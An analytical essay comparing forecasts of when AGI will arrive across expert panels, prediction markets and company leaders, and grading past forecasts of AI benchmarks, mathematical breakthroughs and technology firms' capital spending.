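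The experts therefore gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. For even odds overall, the conditional probability has to reach 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the date is

2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

so the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which works out at 40% by 2047. Their even-odds date must be later than that too.

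These products are only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes | Chance by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the panel's true median is 30%. In other panels, the product is lower than the true median. The two are equal if ranking panelists by how likely they think AGI is gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. Views on AI probably follow roughly this pattern, so 40% is unlikely to be far off, but checking requires the individual answers.

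The panellists were also forecasting opinion, since the question was whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. Brockman already thinks it does, but many researchers disagree, so years could pass between the first serious claim and majority agreement. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count.

### Current AGI forecasts

Company leaders expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in the year he had said three to five. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65%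 chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). By this Legg means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, a lower bar than Hassabis's test.

The AI safety leaders were 59 people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival. Their forecasts were about AI that could do more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it.

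The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets tests that include a long Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions. In late October 2025, the community's median was June 2033, and the middle half of its distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045. These figures were displayed beside a related question by Anthony (2020). A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests, such as school-level mathematics and an old video game. The October 2025 figures predate the models released in 2026, so Metaculus users may well expect AGI sooner now.

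| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Published forecast | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the kinds of thinking people typically can | 65% before 2028 | At least 65% | At least 65% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost all tasks | Two to three years | Not stated | Not stated |
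| Metaculus, October 2025 | "Weakly general" AI passes the easier tests | 50% by August 2027, 75% by March 2031 | 74% | Above 75% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | General AI passes the harder tests | 25% by October 2028, 50% by June 2033, 75% by June 2045 | 37% | 66% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of job roles | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 | 25% | Above 50% |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Below 40% | Below 40% |
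| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | As for LEAP superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Below 20% | 22% |

The last two columns assume that probability rises evenly between the dates each group gave. Where there is no second date to measure from, these columns show only a limit. The leaders' "two to three years" can't be converted, because it could mean anything from a bare majority chance to near certainty. The table omits the AI Futures Project, whose milestones concern coding and AI research rather than AGI itself.

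The gap between Metaculus and the LEAP experts looks different when measured in probabilities rather than median years. Their headline medians are 2033 and 2050, which are 17 years apart. Metaculus users gave AGI about a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2040, while the LEAP experts gave it little more than one in five.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The best evidence on this comes from groups that have made forecasts for more than one definition. On the Metaculus page for Barnett's question in October 2025, the median was August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI, so the harder tests added about six years. One respondent among the safety leaders said that leaving out physical jobs would make the dates one to three years earlier.

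Definitions made a much bigger difference to the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly, but only a 3.8% chance of a year in which world GDP rose more than 15% above its previous peak. They gave a 20.5% chance that by 2050 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. This last milestone was the easiest and had the highest probability despite its deadline being twenty years earlier, though not exactly the same people answered each question.

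A stricter definition of AGI seems to add a few years to the forecasts of people who expect it soon, and decades to the forecasts of those who don't. This makes sense if they disagree about the speed of progress, because the same extra difficulty takes longer to overcome at a slower pace.

It also makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between Legg and the LEAP experts comes from their definitions. Their even-odds dates are about 30 years apart, and Legg's definition is much easier to meet. Metaculus users expected general AI six years after weakly general AI, and subtracting those six years from the gap would leave about 24 years of real disagreement. But the same users expected general AI to take 4.4 times as long as weakly general AI. The LEAP experts' even-odds date was 31 years away when they answered, and dividing that by 4.4 gives seven years, or about 2033 for the easier milestone.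 That is only about six years after Legg's date, so definitions would explain most of the gap. The ratio seems the better guide for a group that expects slow progress, but both calculations treat Legg's definition as equivalent to the easier Metaculus tests, although it is much vaguer.

The forecasts of the safety leaders and the LEAP experts are more directly comparable. Each group's definition is harder to meet in some ways. The leaders' includes physical jobs and requires AI to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's covers every non-physical occupation and requires a product on sale and a majority of the panel. Even if LEAP's requirements add several years, they can't explain the whole gap between 2033 and the late 2050s. Most of that gap is real disagreement, some of which probably comes from who attended, since people who expect AGI to be distant have less reason to work on its dangers.

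Manifold, a prediction market site, has a question on AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that Manifold's dates may differ from those on Metaculus because of Manifold's criteria, which are more subjective but closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even specialists can get the third step wrong. In the first LEAP report, by Murphy and colleagues, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030 and 28% would choose the slow one. As first published, the report presented these shares as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

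Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, found the problem in November by comparing the summary with the question's wording, which was over a hundred pages into the report. Bouchard first objected that the summary had left out the words "best matching". The slow scenario was the lowest option, even for panellists who expected less progress than it described, and in that scenario AI could already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors agreed to restore the phrase.

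A few days later Bouchard raised the more serious objection that a share of votes isn't a probability. The author initially defended the figures, arguing that a panel's collective judgement is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, then took the argument up with the institute and noticed that a footnote described the question in yet another way, as the *probability* that panellists would choose each scenario. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement.

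The error could be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a chance of p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expert's best answer is then

Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In titotal's example, a is 90% and b is 20%, so an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 36%. Working backwards, an answer of 23% implies a chance of only 4%:

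p = (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.04

If b is 5% instead, the same answer implies 21%, so the expert's view of the other panellists matters a great deal.

Correcting the text did not change the answers. One superforecaster who took part said he had misread the question as asking for a probability, and others probably did too. The 23% may therefore mix predicted votes with probabilities. The question was only one of 18 in the report. The institute's 2026 AGI question still relies on the panel's verdict, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answer is at least the probability of a definite event.

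### From adoption to capability

Most business analysts forecast when customers will use AI, which can't be converted into a date for what AI can do without a further assumption, the adoption lag. This is the time between AI first being able to do some work and employers using it on the scale forecast:

Capability date = adoption date − adoption lag

McKinsey's 2023 report, for example, put the automation of half of current work activities in 2045 in its middle scenario. If adoption lags capability by ten years, AI would be able to do that work in 2035, and if the lag is twenty years, in 2025. McKinsey makes its own assumptions about the lag, but a reader who copies only the 2045 date into a table of AGI forecasts implicitly assumes there is none.

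Some adoption forecasts don't depend on new capabilities. The LEAP experts' median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Employers might reach that level by making more use of models they can already buy. From an adoption date, we can firmly conclude only the latest date by which a system must exist. If a forecaster is right that companies will widely use a certain kind of AI in 2035, developers must have built it by then, possibly many years earlier.

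Dates for economic growth need the same assumption, but the growth may never follow. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, on the forecasts of a group of experienced forecasters, includes a suggestion to ask when world energy use will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year, because if AI overpowered humanity, GDP might collapse while the AI's energy use soared. A forecaster who expected that outcome could predict extremely capable AI by 2035 and no economic boom.

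## Checking past forecasts of what AI can do

People have been making dated forecasts of AI for almost seventy years, and those whose dates have passed can be checked. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

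In 2012 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts' dates varied widely and looked much like those of non-experts. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they wrote. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether AI researchers still have this habit or have moved their dates because of real progress. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that the habit isn't the whole explanation. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 37 in the 2022 survey. It fell within the 15-to-25-year range only in 2023, when it was 24 years away.

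This old record is weak evidence about today's forecasters. By 2012, only predictions that were too early could have failed, because dates that were too late had not yet arrived. Most predictors gave a single year with no probability, and nobody had chosen them for accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala showed that knowing about AI had not helped people agree on a date for something decades away. This does not establish whether such knowledge helps in forecasting a benchmark score two years ahead, which is the kind of forecast most of the recent evidence covers.

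### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers, covering AI and other subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the third percentile.

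Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

On AI the two groups were not equal, and both expected too little. The table gives the probability each group put on what happened.

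| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question was about a fixed event, but for the three benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% on these, not 100%, because results should land above the middle of the forecast as often as below it. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to ideal, and their 21.4% and 25% are mild surprises. The superforecasters' 7.2% and 9.3% are worse, though even a good forecaster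 should give a figure that low for one result in ten.

The olympiad was a bad miss for both groups. Their Brier scores were:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

The worst possible Brier score is 1. The experts had thought a gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their score is only a little better because 8.6% is still far from 100%.

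These four failures are not independent, because the results all came from the same few years of progress in language models. Anyone who underestimated that progress would have gotten all four wrong.

The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts expected more progress, but this doesn't prove that they understood AI better. Domain experts also expected more progress than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology, but this made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. These were different experts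 and only two questions, but people may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and that tendency would have made forecasts of AI since 2022 more accurate.

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

### Benchmarks one year ahead

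People who already expect fast progress can be accurate about the near future. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast several results for the end of that year. It recruited mostly through its newsletter and X, and 421 people answered. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so as a group they expected it much sooner than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, in most cases five years or less.

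Epoch AI published the results. The table's last column divides the actual gain by the gain the median respondent expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything higher means AI improved faster than expected.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Real gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
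| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

Some people answered before the organisers added scores for o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Their starting points would have been 2% on FrontierMath and 55% on SWE-bench Verified, so the last column would be different for them.

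The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were close to perfect, though the RE-Bench result comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Another company's model might have scored higher, which would make the RE-Bench forecast too low.

The Cybench forecasts were too low for two reasons, judging by written explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some relied on how hard the tasks seemed and didn't extend the existing trend. Others misjudged what AI companies would publish, rather than what the models could do. They expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny.

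On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once models do well on a benchmark. Both points were fair, but the forecast of 88% was too high. Epoch AI has tested many models on this benchmark, and 87% of its problems had been solved by at least one of them. To reach 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all the tested models combined.

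Survey respondents did well overall. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy was too small to be meaningful.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

AI has already reached several levels that LEAP's members did not expect until 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
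| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, reached around the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2030 | Experts 33% | The same |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026, perhaps 7 in November |
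| First 80% time horizon of eight hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Probably close |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more on FrontierMath for 2030. AI passed that score more than four years early, so about three-quarters of the experts' forecasts for 2030 were already too low. Todd, who expected more of AI than most of the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast a higher score than his a year sooner, at 40% for the end of 2025.

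One cause Todd gives for his own misses is that he read the scores on the wrong scale. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a forecaster can extend them as a trend:

Odds at the end of 2025: 0.407 / 0.593 = 0.69

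If the year began at 24%, the odds rose 2.2-fold, and another such year gives 60%

If it began at 2%, the odds rose 34-fold, and another such year gives 96%

The September score of 94% is far above the first line and slightly above the second. Thinking in odds therefore helps only if the forecaster also picks the right starting point. The score had jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, and it was not obvious whether to count that jump as part of the trend.

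LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In Wave 4 of LEAP, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast almost as soon as the survey closed, scoring 33% according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports a higher score, 53%, by the end of 2025.

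The experts' forecast was too low, but by less than the percentages suggest. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. One lucky solution therefore adds almost seven percentage points to a score. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2's 33% to five. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem and had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by any model.

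The time-horizon forecasts are the most useful of these for comparing groups. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. With about 8.4 months left in the year, the two usual doubling times would have given

Doubling every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

Doubling every four months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

The median forecasts for the 80% horizon at the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, almost exactly what the old seven-month doubling trend gives. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about seven hours, as METR's November figures imply, the horizon at the end of the year will be roughly twice what experts and superforecasters expected. At the recent rate, it would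 then reach eight hours about a month later, more than a year before the superforecasters' date and about three years before the experts'.

Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026. He had the same public measurements as the rest of the panel, so the panel's error came from giving too much weight to the long-run trend when the recent trend was faster.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

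The largest errors were in mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave about 2054 as their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

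A median date of 2054 is compatible with some chance of early success, so the error is smaller than 28 years makes it sound. Nobody can say exactly how much chance the researchers gave to success by November 2026. Suppose, though, that a person thinks the problem is equally likely to fall in any year in which it is still open. The two forecasts then imply these chances of success by that month:

AI researchers, from December 2024: 1 − 0.5^(1.9/29.5) = 4%

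LEAP experts, from September 2025: 1 − 0.4^(1.2/15.3) = 7%

Both groups would have been badly surprised, and by nearly the same amount, although their forecasts of "2054" and "60% by 2040" sound different. The panel's question was also easier to satisfy because it counts a human proof made with substantial AI help. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

LEAP's question may take years to settle formally. Murphy and colleagues set it to resolve on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. If people credit AI with helping, five specialists must then decide whether its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. LEAP's forecasters also gave probabilities for the end of 2027, and their scores for that date may not reflect how well they understood AI. Someone who foresaw the proof could score badly because the institute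 had not yet reported, while someone who also expected AI to succeed could score well by giving a low probability in anticipation of that delay.

Few people foresaw it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who in July 2025 predicted progress of this kind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Besides the proof, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

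AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the 352 respondents' forecasts to be about right overall. Some milestones had come earlier than forecast, but AI still could not fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The researchers' forecasts for ordinary tasks were therefore still about right after seven years, following the release of ChatGPT but before the much larger errors in mathematics.

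### AI 2027

Most scenarios of the future are too vague to grade, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) deliberately filled *AI 2027* with numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The combined pace was about 65% in February 2026. A preliminary update with data up to July raised it to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

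The pace turns into dates easily. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication:

At 65% of the pace: 23 / 0.65 = 35 months, or March 2028

At 75% of the pace: 23 / 0.75 = 31 months, or November 2027

This assumes that the pace stays the same, but in February the authors expected it to slow at first, because companies could not keep adding computing power and staff so quickly, and then to speed up as AI took over more of the research.

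The combined figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably prefer the lower range, since otherwise a subject with many similar predictions would dominate the result.

Results for individual predictions differ much more than the average suggests. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, and revenue was slightly ahead. AI was speeding up software research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much it was helping when the scenario began. The 80% time horizon grew at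 1.04 times the pace in the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

In November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there by an amount the scenario reached only five months later. Real-world progress had been running about a quarter behind the scenario in July, but by this estimate it was now ahead on the scenario's most important variable. The two results don't contradict each other, because the July figure averages many published numbers and the November one comes from an uncertain estimate for a single company. It is too early to conclude from either that the scenario was too fast or too slow.

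The scenario's authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. A process can take far longer than expected but can't take less than no time, so the forecast has a long tail of late dates that pulls the median past the most likely year. The authors therefore thought reality would more likely than not lag the scenario, and a pace of 75% does not mean they were wrong by a quarter.

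The forecasters graded their own predictions, so the grades deserve some suspicion, but they published the list of predictions and results so that others can repeat the grading. Very few forecasters of any kind have done the same.

### Company leaders

Company leaders seldom state a probability or say what would settle their claims, so anyone who grades them has to make those choices. AI Forecast Ledger is an anonymous site that checks its verdicts with two AI models. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. Three came from company leaders, and the site marked all three as missed.

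| Leader | Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI will probably exceed any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce | End of 2025 | Marked as missed; partly right for programming |
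| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI will be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive in the current US presidential term | January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI may exist in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

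The verdict on Altman's forecast is the most debatable. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent alone had over $500 million in annualised revenue, so some agents were clearly doing paid work. But general assistants that book travel or fill in spreadsheets had far fewer users.

The site's one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The other wrong prediction came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

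One correct prediction in five is a poor record, but the site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme. It also grades them only as pass or fail, so a claim that came true a week late would count the same as one that never came true.

Todd looks instead at how late the leaders' predictions came true, and finds the leaders only slightly too optimistic. He writes that if they said something would happen in six months, a reader who allowed six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's claim about code fits this rule fairly well. AI did not write 90% of all code in September 2025, but by late 2026 it wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

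The rule multiplies every waiting time by one to three, which matters little for a claim about next spring but a lot for one about AGI. The outer limit of Amodei's January 2025 claim goes from three years to between three and nine, or 2028 to 2034. Musk's claim about the end of 2025 would not count as wrong until the end of 2027. Nearly all the evidence for the rule comes from short waits, so applying the same factor to long ones is a guess.

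### Which group has done best

In Todd's ranking of forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The ranking fits Todd's own view, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also reports what he got wrong.

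He compares forecasts with results that include FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the 80% time horizon and the solution of open problems in mathematics, along with some figures on revenue and use at work. The capability results are far from independent, because they all improved quickly when AI models became much better at long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI also finds that models that score higher on one of its five benchmarks tend to score higher on the others. Five results with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for these questions, but the ranking of the groups may depend on little more than one event, the speed-up in AI progress that began in 2024.

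The evidence seems to support ranking the public near the bottom. The public's median forecasts were lower than the experts' on FrontierMath and on both time-horizon questions, and educated members of the public were much less accurate in the 2022 tournament.

It is much less clear that superforecasters still do worse than experts. The clearest evidence that they do comes from that tournament, where they gave the four AI results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. In the first three LEAP surveys, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the relevant questions, while superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. By spring 2026, superforecasters predicted a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year than experts did, and they expected an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks the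 panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap.

Superforecasters expected faster progress than any other group on at least one question, which was when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Their answer in a LEAP survey was 2028, the earliest date any group gave. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects to calling them "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI was statistically level with skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. AI still has to pull ahead, but 2028 looks more likely to prove too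 late than too early.

Company leaders are hard to rank because they did not answer the same questions as the other groups. We don't know what FrontierMath score Altman would have predicted, or what LEAP's median forecast would have been for agents joining the workforce. Their staff's forecasts might be a substitute. LEAP's industry members include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and as a group their forecasts did not differ noticeably from those of economists or policy researchers. Either leaders know things that most of these panellists don't, or they make bolder forecasts in public than they would if their answers were scored.

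Benchmark questions may also favour whoever gives the highest forecast. These questions normally count the best score by any model so far, which can rise but never fall. Organisers also prefer tests on which AI still does badly, because scores already near the maximum leave little to forecast, and companies then train their models to do well on the popular tests. An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, so these underestimates began before the latest speed-up in AI progress.

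High forecasts can still be wrong. The AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, can't be a result of test design. On that question, the forecasters who expected fast progress were right about what AI could actually do.

Mathematics does resemble benchmarks in that solutions can be checked. Forecasts of fast progress have done worse where work is hard to check. General-purpose agents did not join the workforce as soon as Altman predicted, and AI sped up software research less in 2025 than *AI 2027* had predicted. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become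 impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but become useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. A forecaster can hold that view and still expect benchmark scores to rise fast, if they consider the scores a poor measure of how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Todd's ranking would place such a forecaster near the top for benchmarks, but it could not show whether their AGI date was right.

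## Checking past forecasts of spending, revenue and economic effects

Patel observed that AI becomes useful more slowly than it becomes impressive, which fits its effects on jobs and productivity so far. Spending and revenue have grown much faster than those effects. The largest technology firms have spent far more on AI than bank analysts expected, and AI companies have brought in more revenue than almost anyone forecast, including people who expected human-level AI by 2030.

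### Capital spending

Analysts' forecasts of capital spending at the biggest technology firms were much too low in both 2024 and 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). At the start of each year, the consensus implied growth of about 20%, but spending rose by more than 50%. This spending ought to be fairly easy to forecast a year ahead, because there are only a few such firms, they publish accounts every quarter, and they tell investors roughly what they plan to spend.

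The table applies those growth forecasts to yearly totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the operators of the largest data centres. The 2026 forecast comes from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, which gives a consensus of $667 billion, up $127 billion since companies began reporting results that winter.

| Year | Growth forecast at the start | Actual growth | Spending forecast | Actual spending | Actual ÷ forecast |
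|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 56% | $185 billion | $241 billion | 1.30 |
| 2025 | 20% | 73% | $289 billion | $416 billion | 1.44 |
| 2026 | 30% | 87% | $540 billion | $777 billion | 1.44 |

The last total includes an estimate for the end of 2026. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) gives a similar total for five companies, with $330 billion spent in the first half of the year and $469 billion expected in the second.

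Spending totals for the same year vary with the companies included and probably with the treatment of leased equipment. For 2025, Tom's Hardware's figures imply about $410 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone, while Otto (2026) gives $379 billion for the largest data-centre operators. This 8% gap is small compared with forecast errors of 30–44%, but it would matter when judging a forecast that missed by 10%.

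Estimates of spending by the four companies quickly went out of date. In August 2025, *A $400 billion bonanza* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025) reported that Wall Street expected them to spend $350 billion that year and $402 billion in 2026. They spent more in 2025 than analysts had expected for 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their plans for 2026 as $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, 84% above the August 2025 estimate for 2026.

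Some analysts saw the problem at the time. Roth Capital Partners, an investment bank, pointed out that the four companies' spending had risen by $81 billion in 2024 and was heading for a rise of $115 billion in 2025, yet the consensus was for a rise of only about $50 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs wrote in December 2025 that, judging by past technology booms, 2026 spending could exceed the consensus of $527 billion by up to $200 billion. In a January note quoted by Fortune (2026), its analysts told clients that spending would beat the consensus but that its growth would begin to slow. They were right except about the slowdown. Even $727 billion, the top of their December range, now looks about $50 billion too low.

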